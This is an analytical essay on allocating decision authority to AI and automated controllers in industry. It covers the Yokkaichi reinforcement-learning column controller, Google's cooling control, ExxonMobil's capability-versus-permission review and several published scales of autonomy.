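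Wiese's forecast is less persuasive. He suggests that a probabilistic response of 80 per cent might soon become 99 per cent, which would be close to deterministic across a whole plant. But a supervisor that decides every five minutes makes 288 decisions a day, and at 99 per cent about three would be wrong. Wiese also expects AI to replace today's distributed control systems, the computers that run a plant's control loops, and eventually the loops themselves. The engineers behind the main deployments have been more conservative and kept the conventional controls underneath the AI.

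### Distant sites and retiring operators

Calling an operator to an offshore platform may require a helicopter flight, so stopping for help is less practical there than at a site with an operator in the next building. Control Design lists remote and hazardous places among the most attractive for unmanned operation. Keeping people off these sites also protects them from being hurt there. If the connection to the control room fails, the system has to act on the instructions it already has, and an objective with limits covers more situations than a list of steps.

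Some plants are losing the people whose knowledge would go into a written procedure. Masataka Masutani, a production manager at the Japanese chemical company JSR, said in an announcement by Yokogawa (2022) that experienced staff in the petrochemical industry were ageing and that the industry lacked people to replace them.

There is little evidence yet for the argument about remote sites. The owners of the chemical plant, data centres and buildings described below all relied on having operators available to take over.

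### Two valves at Yokkaichi

The chemical-plant deployment is at a distillation column in Yokkaichi, Japan, that purifies butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber. The plant belonged to JSR until 2022 and now belongs to ENEOS Materials. The column runs partly on waste heat, and operators adjusted two valves about every fifteen minutes to hold the liquid level steady while using as much of that heat as possible. Staff had tried and failed to automate the job with ordinary control loops and with advanced process control. Sudden weather changes kept upsetting the balance.

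Yokogawa, which makes industrial control systems, used reinforcement learning to train a controller by trial and error on a simulator of the column. Engineers then compared the controller's choices with past and live plant data, and returned it to training if they couldn't explain its behaviour or see a clear energy benefit. For the next six months, according to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, operators reviewed its recommendations and typed in the valve positions they accepted. The controller moved the valves itself only after those six months, within rule-based limits and with the existing alarms and interlocks still active.

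The first continuous run lasted 35 days, from 17 January to 21 February 2022, without a manual takeover or any off-specification product. In Yokogawa's customer interview *"A world's first" is now routine*, a member of the plant's staff recalls operators telephoning during the run to ask whether they could stop the AI, because it was using the valves in ways they had not thought of.

The vendor, Yokogawa (2023), reported that over most of a year, with outdoor temperatures varying by about 40°C, the controller used 40 per cent less steam than manual operation. According to a footnote, the figure covers only the steam previously used to maintain the liquid level, not the plant's total steam use. The announcement doesn't describe a side-by-side test that would separate the controller's effect from changes in feed or operating practice.

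The controller's years of use are better evidence than the percentage. In 2026 Yoshiro Sakura, a manager at ENEOS Materials, told Yokogawa's user conference that the controller had been in routine production for more than four years, with no problems caused by the model. Yokogawa sponsored coverage of the talk, but a plant that can switch off a controller at any time is unlikely to keep it for four years if it causes trouble.

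The system could choose only how far to open two valves, and when. People chose the column, the target level, the product specification, the limits and the reward function, which is the formula for the score. Takamitsu Matsubara, whose institute developed the algorithm with Yokogawa, calls the design of that function the key to reinforcement learning, because engineers use it to build in what they know about the process. In designing it, the engineers also had to decide how to weigh a steadier level against waste heat.

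In terms of the column from the first section, this would fall somewhere between assignments (a) and (c). The controller was given a result to pursue, but it did not set the production rate or purity. It also moved valves directly, which a supervisor does not do. Sakura says ENEOS looked for a process that still needed frequent manual action and left alone the loops that already worked.

People also appear to have done most of the adapting. Plant staff describe building a new model while keeping the current one as a fallback. Yokogawa's accounts differ on what happened after maintenance. According to the 2023 announcement, the same model stayed in use after changes to the plant, but according to the later interview, an improved version started in April 2022. The two accounts may refer to different shutdowns.

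### Cooling Google's data centres

DeepMind's first system for Google, in 2016, only made recommendations. Neural networks trained on sensor records predicted power usage effectiveness (PUE), a building's total energy use divided by the energy its computers use. Other networks predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour so that the system could reject actions likely to break a limit. DeepMind tested the system on a live data centre and reported a 40 per cent cut in cooling energy, equivalent to a 15 per cent cut in PUE overhead, the part of PUE above 1. At a site with a PUE of 1.10, that would lower it to 1.085.

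Operators liked the advice but found it laborious to carry out. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes the system that replaced it, which controlled the cooling directly. Every five minutes, the system read thousands of sensors, predicted how different combinations of actions would affect energy use, discarded the low-confidence ones, and chose the combination with the lowest predicted energy use that met the safety constraints. The local control system checked the instructions against its own limits before acting on them. Operators could leave AI control at any time, and the site would return to its ordinary rules.

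This objective was much broader than the one at Yokkaichi and allowed billions of possible actions. Dan Fuenffinger, one of the operators, was struck that the system had learned to use winter conditions to make colder water than normal, which reduced the energy needed for cooling. But Google had limited the system to a narrower operating range than the equipment allowed, accepting smaller savings in exchange for reliability.

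Google reported that the improvement in energy used per unit of cooling grew from 12 per cent at launch to about 30 per cent after nine months. It measured this against the sites' historical performance, so other improvements to the plant since then could have contributed.

Current use is harder to establish. Gamble and Gao wrote in 2018 that the system was operating in multiple data centres. Data Centre Magazine (2026) describes DeepMind's networks as deployed across Google's global fleet, but supports this with figures from the 2016 recommendation system and misreports the 15 per cent cut in overhead as a 15 per cent improvement in total PUE. It doesn't give the number of sites or any recent savings. Other companies are still testing the idea. Telecompaper's *NTT Data, Daikin begin AI cooling optimisation trial for data centres* reports a proof of concept due to start in July 2026.

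### Alternate days in two buildings

The most careful measurement comes from trials by Luo and colleagues at DeepMind, Google and the building-controls company Trane. They adapted the data-centre method to the chiller plants of a university campus and of a complex with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. For three months at each site, they alternated daily between the learned controller and Trane's rule-based one. They excluded the first two hours after each switch, so that one controller's decisions wouldn't affect the other's results, and compared only hours with similar weather and demand. The learned controller used 9 per cent less energy on the campus and 13 per cent less at the mixed-use complex.

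Its method shows what pursuing an objective within limits can mean in practice. Ten neural networks, trained from different starting points, predict the consequences of each candidate action over the next fifteen minutes. Their average prediction is *μ*, and the spread between them, *σ*, indicates how unsure they are. For a quantity that must stay below a limit *u*, the controller keeps only the actions for which

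$$\mu_c + \sigma_c \le u$$

and from these it normally takes the one with the smallest

$$\mu_E + \sigma_E$$

where the subscript *c* marks the limited quantity and *E* the energy use. Uncertainty counts against an action in both tests. In 5 per cent of its decisions the controller reverses this preference and tries something promising that it is unsure about, so that it can learn from the result. It retrains every day on the data collected so far.

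| Decision | Who made it in the trials |
|---|---|
| Temperature setpoint of each chiller | Learned controller |
| Condenser-water temperature and flow | Learned controller |
| Number of pumps and cooling towers running | Learned controller |
| Number of chillers running | Rules that the engineers wrote |
| Order in which the chillers take turns | Outside the trial |
| Limits on settings and measurements | The researchers, Trane and the building managers |
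| Objective of least energy | The researchers |
| When AI control may begin | Trane's operator |

Of the three deployments, this one comes closest to assignment (c), because the objective was to use the least energy within limits. The engineers kept control of the number of chillers running because the controller looked only fifteen minutes ahead, while each chiller could switch on and off no more than once in two hours to limit wear. If the new controller broke a limit by more than the permitted margin, or found no acceptable action, the rule-based controller took over again.

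The trials may have understated the savings for an average building, because the team had tuned the rule-based controllers beforehand. But they may overstate the savings for a full year with a hot summer, because they ran as the seasons changed, and savings were larger in cool weather and at low demand. Savings grew over time at one site, but the researchers could not tell whether the controller was learning, their software fixes had helped, or autumn had left more room for improvement. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) classifies the work as two field experiments rather than a lasting deployment. It also does not count Google's own system as confirmed reinforcement learning, for lack of a primary source, although Luo and colleagues describe that system's algorithm as similar to theirs.

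The trials also complicate the claim that an objective saves people the work of writing rules. The controller needed 59 constraints on its actions and 24 on measurements, and the building managers had never had to express their requirements so exactly. Sometimes the constraints conflicted and left no permitted action, and sometimes they kept the learned controller from doing something sensible that the rule-based one did. The team and Trane corrected the constraints as problems came up. Past data helped less than one might expect, because the old controller had varied its settings so rarely that the networks learned to ignore those settings.

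At the savings rates in the trials, a site that spends $1 million a year on power for its chillers would save $90,000 to $130,000 a year. That would pay for a modest installation, but perhaps not for months of work by specialists. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that no off-the-shelf algorithm would have worked, and that wide use depends on reducing the engineering needed at each new building.

Bad decisions also usually did little harm while the system learned to control cooling, because the managers could tolerate small, brief violations of the measurement limits. On a more dangerous process, the objections in TR 5469 would apply to both the exploratory moves and the daily retraining.

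### How far language-model agents have got

The controllers at Yokkaichi, in Google's data centres and in the two buildings are all numerical, so they cannot read a maintenance log or plan a repair. Language models can attempt both, so in principle they could take on objectives as broad as running a production line. *Foundation-Model-Based Agents in Industrial Automation* (Henkel, Gehlhoff and colleagues, 2026) reviews how mature such systems are. A foundation model is a large model trained on broad data that developers can adapt to many tasks, and language models are the main kind.

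The reviewers searched four databases in September 2025 for work published since 2020 and found 2,341 separate records. They kept the 88 publications that described an actual application, implementation or case study in which a foundation model helped make decisions. Then they graded each system by technology readiness level, a nine-point scale from basic principles to operational use.

| Readiness level | Stage | Publications | Share |
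|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Basic principles to proof of concept | 14 | 15.9% |
| 4–6 | Laboratory validation to demonstration | 66 | 75.0% |
| 7–9 | System prototype to operational use | 8 | 9.1% |

Even the 9.1 per cent may overstate routine use, because level 7 includes prototypes. Many of the systems also have little to do with running equipment. One system can have several purposes, and Henkel and colleagues recorded 230 across the 88 publications, of which 71 were helping users and 23 were control. The most commonly reported limitation was doubt about whether results would hold under other conditions or at real sites, followed by invented or unstable output and by a shortage of good data.

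These figures count publications rather than plants, and they don't measure how well numerical controllers perform. The Yokkaichi and Google systems fall outside the review because they contain no foundation model. Companies may keep working systems confidential, which would make the deployed share look too small. The review also excluded purely conceptual papers, which makes the earliest stage look too small. The reviewers often had to infer a system's readiness from how its developers had tested it. Because 80 of the 88 publications date from 2024 or 2025, few of the systems had had time to operate for years. The search also predates the 2026 trials in which language models supervise simulated plants.

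The low share of deployments therefore cannot show that language-model agents fail in industry, but it does mean that advocates of broad objectives do not yet have a body of published operating experience to cite, as ENEOS does for its two valves. A year after the search, Ren and colleagues, who favour goal-directed agents, still described industrial applications as at an early stage and often dependent on predefined workflows, in which people write the steps.

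## The case for setting authority function by function

The controllers at Yokkaichi, in Google's data centres and in the two buildings each had more freedom in some tasks than in others. The chiller controller, for example, chose temperatures and flows, while written rules determined how many chillers ran. Advocates of a third answer think designers should divide authority like this deliberately, by splitting the work into functions and deciding how much the system may do in each without approval.

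### Four functions, four settings

The best-known version of the idea is in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000). They divide a task that people and machines share into four functions: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. A designer can set each function anywhere between fully manual and fully automatic, which extends a single scale Sheridan and Verplank drew up in 1978. For a grade change on the distillation column, the four settings might look like this.

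| Function | Work during the grade change | Possible setting |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Read temperatures, flows and laboratory results | Automatic |
| Analysing it | Estimate when the distillate will meet the new specification | Automatic, with the uncertainty on display |
| Deciding | Choose when to send the distillate to the product tank | System recommends, operator approves |
| Acting | Change the reflux and switch the valves in order | Automatic after approval |

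Calling this arrangement "mostly automated" would be true, but it would hide the one point at which the plant still depends on a person.

Under the model, designers choosing the settings first consider four effects on the people who remain: mental workload, awareness of what the system is doing, complacency and loss of skill. An operator who never chooses a reflux rate, for example, will eventually find it hard to do so. Designers then consider how reliable the automation is, what consequences a wrong decision or action would have, and how easily the new part fits with the rest of the system.

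The main reason for treating functions separately is that the answers differ between them. An operator can check the column supervisor's estimate of when the distillate will be pure enough against a laboratory sample, but if the supervisor opens the wrong valve, impure distillate is already running into a tank of good product. A designer could reasonably automate the estimate and keep a person in charge of the valve. But the criteria are only a list of things to consider, and the designer still has to decide how much lost skill is worth accepting for a lighter workload.

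Several airlines found that one automation setting for a whole cockpit doesn't work. Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, quote a 2013 report on flight-path systems from a working group that advised the US aviation regulator. According to the report, the airlines had begun with a rigid ladder of automation levels, but found that pilots can switch on the autopilot, the automatic throttle and other features independently, in combinations that don't fit on a ladder. The airlines then rewrote their policies so that pilots could use whichever combination suited the situation.

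Fottner, Clauer and colleagues (2021) instead divide warehouse and factory logistics into layers, from moving goods at the bottom to planning at the top, and give each layer a stage from 0 to 5. The driverless vehicles in their example steer freely around obstacles, which is stage 4, but take their transport orders from a central computer, which is stage 2. The fleet's planning software might reach stage 3. Their matrix of layers and stages describes a fleet better than a single number, but it doesn't show which stage a designer should choose.

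### Authority that changes with the situation

A single function may also need different settings at different times. In June 2026 four companies agreed to study a 325,000-tonne ore carrier whose crew could leave the bridge unmanned on deep-sea voyages, but only in defined low-risk conditions such as open ocean, as MarineLink's *ABS and Partners to Develop Conditional Unmanned Bridge* (2026) reports. Otherwise the crew would keep watch as usual. The project is still a concept study. Kei (2026), vice president for technology at ABS, a partner in the project that assesses the safety of ships, describes autonomy at sea in *MASS Momentum* as a continuum that still relies on people aboard or ashore. The International Maritime Organization adopted a code for autonomous ships in May 2026, but it is not mandatory.

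The chiller trials used a simple form of this, a rule that handed control back to the conventional controller. On the distillation column, a designer might let the supervisor set the reflux freely while the feed composition stays within the range engineers have tested and the product analyser is working. If the analyser fails, the supervisor may only recommend a reflux rate. If the pressure approaches the trip limit, the supervisor can no longer make recommendations, and the regulatory loops hold setpoints that engineers chose in advance.

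Such a rule needs a reliable check of the situation. If the supervisor itself determines whether the feed is normal, one misreading can both cause a bad decision and give the supervisor the authority to carry it out. A separate, simple program with its own sensors is better suited to the check. The rule also needs a margin, since a feed composition hovering at the edge of the tested range would otherwise switch the supervisor's authority on and off every few minutes. Engineers could withdraw authority as soon as the feed leaves the range and restore it only after the feed has stayed back inside for an hour.

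A harder problem is that authority returns to people when conditions get worse, which is the handover that critics of task-level control complain about. This handover should matter less on the ore carrier, where there is usually plenty of warning before the ship leaves the open ocean, than on a column whose feed can change within minutes.

### ExxonMobil's procedure

*Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) turns the distinction between capability and authority into a review procedure for AI agents at the oil company ExxonMobil. It compares an agent to an employee who is able to do a job but must get approval first. Reviewers place each system on two scales, one for what it can do and one for what the company lets it do.

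| Level | Capability (C): the system can | Allowed autonomy (A): the system may | What people do at this level of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Recognise patterns and return a result | Carry out one local task when a person calls it | Do the work, using the agent as a tool |
| 2 | Reason well enough to advise | Recommend, but not act | Give instructions, decide and act |
| 3 | Plan and use tools to finish a defined task | Carry out several steps under supervision | Supervise |
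| 4 | Plan and finish open-ended work from a goal | Pursue a goal within fixed constraints | Set the goal and constraints |
| 5 | Run, monitor and adapt a whole operation | Make and carry out decisions within a policy | Set the policy |

The reviewers begin with capability, which they judge from observable behaviour such as planning and the use of tools. This sets a ceiling, so a system rated C4 can go no higher than A4. Next they ask whether the risk at the ceiling is acceptable, given the possible harm, whether people could reverse the system's actions, who would be accountable and what safeguards exist. If the answer is no, they go down one level and ask again. The result is

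$$A^{*}=\max\{\,a\le C:\ \text{the risk at level } a \text{ is acceptable}\,\}$$

If the risk is unacceptable even at A1, the company should not deploy the system in that form, and its developers have to redesign it.

The largest step on the second scale is from A3 to A4. At A3, a person must approve the agent's actions, the agent must be able to reverse them, or the damage must be limited in some other way. At A4, nobody approves individual steps and some actions may be irreversible, so safety depends on how well people wrote the goal and the constraints. Zheng and colleagues expect most applications to stay between A1 and A3. They cite a coding agent's change to a shared program as an example of a reversible action, and an agent's commands to a chemical process as an example of irreversible ones.

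That second example is too broad for the distillation column, where operators can reprocess impure distillate but can't recover vented gas. A supervisor could therefore qualify for A3 when adjusting the reflux but not when opening a vent. This supports dividing authority more finely than one level per application.

The ceiling also fits language-model agents better than ordinary controllers. Read literally, the capability scale would put the Yokkaichi controller at C1, because it turns measurements into valve positions without reasoning or planning. That would limit it to A1, where it could act only when a person called it. Yet it has worked unprompted in routine production for years. Zheng and colleagues say that a less capable system may receive more freedom within a tightly constrained scope, but their ceiling does not allow this. The problem arises because the A scale combines how widely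 a system acts with how closely people watch it, so a controller that does one small job entirely by itself has no obvious place on the scale.

### Two agents held below their capability

ExxonMobil has used the procedure on two deployed systems. The first repairs gaps in a large data platform that collects live readings from drilling sensors so staff can monitor operations. When a user asks the system to find and fix missing data, a coordinating agent sends the request to specialised agents. One finds the gap, another reads the job logs to work out the cause, and a third starts a job to fill the gap. Each specialist usually takes three or four reasoning steps, because language models become less reliable over longer chains.

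Each specialist agent alone would rate C3. Zheng and colleagues rate the whole system C4 because together the agents break a general goal into tasks and complete them. Zheng and colleagues don't rate it C5 because the system does not continuously monitor itself and adapt.

The company still holds the system at A3. A badly judged repair job could corrupt other data that depends on the platform, introduce errors that nobody notices, or waste a lot of computing time. A person therefore watches the results, approves the important actions and can reverse them. The reviewers saw no need for a lower level, because staff can check the output against the true data and undo the repairs. The system also records every action, passes the user's identity to each tool and limits how many times an agent can repeat a step. A2, in which the agents recommend repairs and people carry them out, would also have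 been workable.

The second system advises engineers in oil and gas fields, who review about 20,000 written reports a year. It can search databases and operating procedures, interpret equipment drawings, look for signs of failure in sensor data and calculate the equipment size a well needs. The reviewers rated the system C3, with some signs of C4, because its coordinating agent passes each question to one specialist instead of planning a series of steps.

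The system could in principle work at A3, but the company holds it at A2, where it only gives advice. There is no independent record to check its conclusions against, and interpreting a report correctly often takes engineering experience that nobody has written down. Most of the actions that follow are also irreversible, such as installing the wrong size of equipment deep in a well. At A2, an error is a bad recommendation, which an engineer has a chance to catch. Zheng and colleagues would let individual tasks move up to A3 if they are narrow and reversible and the automatic checks on them improve.

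The two cases explain the procedure well because capability had little to do with how much authority each system received. The more capable system received more because people could check and undo its data repairs, which they could not do with a decision about a well.

Each case also has a weakness. A repair is reversible in practice only if someone notices that it was wrong, and the reviewers' list of risks includes errors that go unnoticed. The safeguard for the oilfield adviser is an engineer's judgement, but an engineer with no independent record to consult may struggle to spot a plausible mistake. An engineer who checks the adviser by rereading all twenty thousand reports a year, about 80 per working day, gains little from having it.

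### An autonomy score for supply chains

A permission granted on paper doesn't show how independently a system behaves in use. Trumpler, Furlan de Assis and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment*, propose measuring this for the AI agents that order stock, plan transport and do similar work in supply chains. Their score uses the record of an agent's tasks. The initiative rate is the share of tasks that the agent created for itself, and the consultation rate is the share on which it asked for information or approval:

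$$IR=\frac{N_I}{N},\qquad CR=\frac{N_C}{N}$$

where *N* is the number of tasks, *N*ᵢ the number the agent created and *N*꜀ the number that involved a consultation. The autonomy score is

$$AS=w_1\,IR+w_2\,(1-CR),\qquad w_1+w_2=1$$

where neither weight can be negative. Suppose a purchasing agent completes 20 tasks in a week. It created 12 of them itself and consulted a manager on 5. With equal weights,

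$$AS=0.5\times\frac{12}{20}+0.5\times\left(1-\frac{5}{20}\right)=0.675$$

The company has to use its judgement to set the weights. The same week scores 0.63 if initiative has a weight of 0.8, and 0.72 if it has a weight of 0.2. Trumpler and colleagues suggest that regulated or safety-critical businesses put more weight on consultation. The company also has to decide what range of scores is acceptable.

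The score measures how responsibility was shared, not how good the decisions were. It treats all tasks alike, so a routine order for packaging counts as much as a contract worth millions. It also depends on how the agent divides its work. If the purchasing agent splits each of its own 12 tasks in two and still consults on 5 tasks, its score rises to about 0.80, although it has no more authority than before. The score would work best for alerting a manager to sudden rises in one agent's score, so the manager can check what changed, provided the agent's way of recording tasks stays the same.

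Trumpler and colleagues tested the score in the beer distribution game, a standard simulation in which a factory, distributor, wholesaler and retailer each try to hold enough stock without paying to store too much. Orders and deliveries are each delayed by two weeks, which makes it easy to over-order. A language model played each company for ten weeks. Across 240 games, the researchers varied the instructions for one company at a time, using five descriptions of the user's role, from being in charge of everything to only observing.

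Higher autonomy was associated with lower costs for the distributor and higher costs for the retailer. Based on the fitted lines, raising the autonomy score by 0.3 would save the distributor about 63 euros, against an average cost of 211, and cost the retailer about 21, against an average of 157. The results for the factory and wholesaler were too noisy to show an effect. These findings weakly support the view that no single amount of autonomy suits a whole chain. Neither of the two clear results would remain significant after a standard correction for testing four companies, although a combined test of the trend along the chain gave somewhat stronger evidence. The agents also performed poorly. Their standing goal was a 95 per cent service level, but the retailer filled only 29 per cent of its orders on average.

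The instructions did not control the agents very precisely. Scores clustered towards the top of the range, averaging 0.83, even though some agents had been told to do nothing that needed judgement without the user's approval. The simulated user approved every request, so the agents could not have been acting alone to avoid refusals. A designer who wants to withhold authority should therefore do it in the software, for instance by giving the agent no way to place an order, rather than by prompting it to check first.

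### An unexplained judgement of acceptable risk

ExxonMobil's procedure depends at every step on whether the risk is acceptable, and Zheng and colleagues don't say how to decide that. They use the company's existing risk questionnaires and advise other companies to use their own questionnaires. Two reviewers with different views of risk could follow the same steps, with one arriving at A2 and the other at A4. The procedure was meant to lead different teams to consistent conclusions about similar systems, but the study of how much their judgements vary is still to come.

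They reply that a company should already have a way of assessing risk, and that keeping this assessment separate lets reviewers change the permitted level without reassessing the system's capability. This is a fair answer for ExxonMobil, which has trained advisers and two years of experience with its review process, but it is less helpful to a small chemical plant that has neither.

Such a plant could weigh the expected loss from acting against the cost of stopping, as in the case for task-level control, but for each function separately. This helps because a single figure for the whole column would have to cover everything from a tank of impure distillate to a burst vessel. Separating the functions shows which ones, such as opening a vent valve, need a good estimate of the chance of error, but it doesn't provide that estimate.

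### When one decision settles another

A division of authority works only if people can make one decision without settling another, and physical processes often don't allow this. In the distillation column, the vapour that reaches the condenser leaves as either reflux or distillate:

$$V=L+D$$

where *V* is the boilup, *L* the reflux and *D* the distillate. Suppose people keep authority over the production rate and let the system set the reflux. By Jacobsen and Skogestad's figures, the column at full capacity has a boilup of about 4 moles per second, a reflux of about 3.25 and a distillate flow of about 0.75. If the system raises the reflux by 2 per cent, the distillate falls by about 9 per cent, because the boilup can't rise to make up the difference. The system has cut production without ever having had authority over it. To keep the distillate within 1 per cent of what people ordered,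 the designer would have to limit changes in the reflux to about 0.2 per cent, which leaves the system little to decide.

Engineers can find conflicts of this kind before the plant runs by using the process equations to identify which quantities move together. When boilup is below its limit, the system can raise boilup and reflux together without changing production. The designer can therefore make the system's authority depend on load, allowing large changes in reflux at ordinary loads but requiring approval for them at full capacity.

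The influence of analysis on decisions is harder to deal with. If the column's supervisor dismisses a temperature reading as a sensor fault and leaves it off the display, the operator with authority to approve the grade change decides without seeing it, and the supervisor has largely made the decision. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that advice at A2 can make human decisions worse. A designer can reduce the problem by always showing the raw readings, though an operator facing hundreds of them may miss the one that matters.

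Separate systems can also combine in ways that no reviewer considered. Zheng and colleagues sensibly assess agents within one application together, as when they rated four data specialists collectively as a C4 system. That method doesn't cover two applications that affect the same cooling water but are approved by different teams in different months. Jamieson and Skraaning, who study control rooms, point out that process plants already mix protections, controllers, scripts and programs so thoroughly that assigning a level to any combination is speculative.

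### How thin the evidence is

Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that dividing automation into functions and situations solves much. They argue that if a designer needs a separate scale for each function and a different setting for each circumstance, the result may describe one plant in detail without helping anyone predict how the next will perform. They also object that the experiments behind such models provide little evidence about complex work. Of 18 studies in an influential 2014 review, only four had participants who weren't students. When Jamieson and Skraaning later tested licensed nuclear operators in a realistic simulator, they did not find the trade-off reported in the review, in which more automation helps people in routine work but hurts them when the automation fails.

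Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied in 2020, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, that the nuclear study was not a fair test. In the simulator, a plant valve failed while the automation supporting the operators kept working, so the study couldn't show what happens when automation fails. It also had no measure of routine performance and may have had too few crews to detect a difference. These objections are serious, but they don't strengthen the earlier evidence. Wickens and colleagues accept that the review lacked studies of real operators in complex settings, and that the question is still open in those settings.

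Three years earlier, Wickens (2017) had defended the model's usefulness in design in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, arguing that both simpler and more elaborate versions could meet some of the doubts about it. But this dispute is about how people perform with different kinds of automation. None of these experiments compared plants whose designers divided authority by function with plants whose designers didn't. ExxonMobil's two cases don't supply that evidence, because Zheng and colleagues report no error rates or costs for either system, and neither one operates a chemical process.

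Thomas Sheridan, one of the three researchers who proposed the four-function model, doubts that allocating work between people and machines can become a science. EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles* quotes his view that the design of large systems will remain "a matter mostly of experience, art, and iterative trial and error". Defenders of ExxonMobil's procedure can accept this view, because the procedure gives a company a fairly easy way to learn from experience. The data-repair system can begin by recommending repairs at A2, move to A3 once staff trust it and can reverse its mistakes, and go back to A2 if conditions change.

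## Whether a scale of autonomy helps a designer

ExxonMobil's reviewers record each decision about authority as a level, such as A2 or A3. Equipment makers, regulators and AI researchers also use numbered levels, partly because a number fits easily into a contract or presentation. But the common scales rank different things, so the same distillation column can be at the bottom of one and near the top of another.

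### What the levels put in order

The best-known scale comes from *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), which reviewed how a human operator and a computer could share control of underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms. Its ten levels run from a person doing everything to a computer doing the whole job. At level 5 the computer acts if the person approves. At level 6 it acts unless the person stops it within a limited time, and at level 7 it acts first and must then report what it did. Above level 7, the levels differ mainly in who decides whether the person is told. The levels described a designer's options, and Sheridan and Verplank did not think any existing machine could work at the top of the scale.

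Gamer and Isaksson, in *Autonomous systems*, proposed six levels for the equipment maker ABB, modelled on those for self-driving cars. The levels combine the scope of the automated task with the role left to people. At level 2, the system takes control for limited periods when an operator asks, like a ship's autopilot on a planned route. At level 3, it takes control in certain situations while people confirm its solutions or stand by as a fallback. At level 4, it has full control in certain situations and learns from its past actions.

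A five-stage maturity model for manufacturing, from 2023, grades technology instead. Assessors score a factory's features, including data handling, cybersecurity and measurement, and combine the scores. The developers tried it on an assembly cell for vehicle electronics. The cell scored 4 out of 5 for reconfiguring itself but only 1 each for self-repair, self-optimisation and self-protection, so the category covering these features scored 2. A buyer who saw only the 2 would miss the cell's main strength. The developers advise reading the feature scores separately, and accept that most manufacturers aren't aiming for the highest levels.

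In its *Artificial Intelligence Strategic Plan* for 2023 to 2027, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission sorts the uses of AI in nuclear plants that it may have to review into five "notional" levels, according to who makes the decisions and whether the AI could affect safety, security or control. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) names its levels after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. It treats autonomy as a choice that developers make separately from an agent's capability.

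| Scale | What it puts in order | Lowest level | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sheridan and Verplank, 1–10 | Who decides and who is told | Person does everything | Computer decides, acts and chooses whether to report |
| ABB, 0–5 | Scope of the task and role of people | No autonomy, though simple automation may be present | System runs everything in all situations |
| Manufacturing maturity model, 1–5 | Maturity of the factory's technology | Unconnected machines that rely on operators | Factory that adapts to the unforeseen by itself |
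| NRC, 0–4 | Role of AI in decisions | No AI | AI operates the plant without human oversight |
| Feng and colleagues, 1–5 | Role of the user | User plans and directs the work | User can only watch or switch the agent off |

### The column on three scales

Applying three of the scales to the column shows how much they differ. The ratings below follow the published definitions as closely as possible, although the NRC wrote its levels for nuclear plants. In the third and fourth rows, the supervisor sets the column's temperature and reflux by itself within limits, while an operator watches and takes over if necessary.

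| Arrangement | ABB | NRC | Feng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Temperature loop | 0 | 0 | Closest to 5 |
| (b) Grade-change procedure | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| (c) Least energy, using an optimiser built on equations | 3 | 0 | 4 |
| (c) Least energy, using a trained model | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| (c) Trained model, with an operator approving each setpoint | 1 or 3 | 2 | 1 or 4 |

The temperature loop ranks lowest on two of the scales, because Gamer and Isaksson allow extensive low-level automation at level 0 and the NRC counts only AI. It ranks highest on the third because Feng and colleagues consider the user's involvement, and nobody is involved in moving the steam valve once an operator has entered a setpoint.

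The NRC's levels separate two supervisors that the other scales treat alike. Under the agency's definitions, an automated system follows rules that people wrote in advance, while an autonomous system learns from data when to act and what to do. An optimiser that solves the energy problem from equations therefore counts as automation, but a trained model that chooses the same reflux is at level 3. The distinction makes sense for a regulator, because a trained model is harder to verify, but it is less useful to an engineer deciding how much to delegate, since both supervisors make the same decisions.

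The last row is the hardest to classify. A supervisor that needs approval for every setpoint could be at ABB's level 1, which is decision support, or at level 3, which also includes people confirming the system's solutions. An operator who approves a setpoint every five minutes and one who steps in twice a year could therefore both be working with a level 3 system. Feng and colleagues' scale has a similar overlap, because level 1 agents wait for approval before carrying out anything they suggest, and level 4 agents also seek approval for consequential actions. The two levels are supposed to differ in who makes the plan, but that isn't obvious on a column where the supervisor proposes setpoints and the operator knows the day's orders.

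Each scale also leaves a large design choice open. ABB's level 3 gives the system control in certain situations, but the designer must define those situations by writing the operating envelope. The NRC's level 3 could cover a model that only adjusts the reflux or one that also sets the production rate. Feng and colleagues' level 4 specifies when the agent consults its user, but not which decisions the agent may make.

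The scale also ties how independently an agent acts to how easily its user can take over, though a plant should decide these separately. At level 2, the user can take over the agent's work at any time. At level 3, there may be no direct way to take over, and at level 5 the user has only an emergency off-switch. A plant designer would usually want the manual override to be most dependable on the system that asks for help least often. Google's cooling controller acted independently but had a manual override, so it has no obvious place on the scale.

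Nor does any of the three ratings settle which limit the column's supervisor should relax when demand exceeds capacity.

### Measuring goals and uncertainty

Antsaklis measures autonomy without referring to levels of human involvement. Having defined it in terms of goals and uncertainties, he multiplies the two:

$$L = M_G \times M_U$$

Here *M*ᴳ measures the number, complexity and importance of the goals that the system achieves. *M*ᵁ measures the number, size and frequency of the uncertainties under which it achieves them.

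Antsaklis's measure can reverse the ranking that Feng and colleagues would give. The temperature loop never calls an operator, whereas the energy supervisor working through that loop calls one when demand exceeds capacity. The loop alone therefore ranks as more autonomous on a scale of human involvement. But the supervisor and loop together can do everything the loop does alone, and can also keep the products pure and the energy use low when the feed composition changes. They achieve more goals under more uncertainties, so they rank higher on Antsaklis's measure whatever numbers anyone chooses.

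The rankings differ because the loop's task is so small. Antsaklis gives the example of a simple thermostat, which relies on residents to change the setting when they go out or go to bed. A smart thermostat can work this out from occupancy sensors. The simple one never asks for help, but it needs more help to keep people comfortable with the least energy. In the same way, an operator has to keep correcting the temperature loop's setpoint as the feed changes. Antsaklis also expresses this as

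$$L = \frac{M_G}{M_I}$$

where *M*ᴵ measures the outside intervention that the system needs to achieve its goals.

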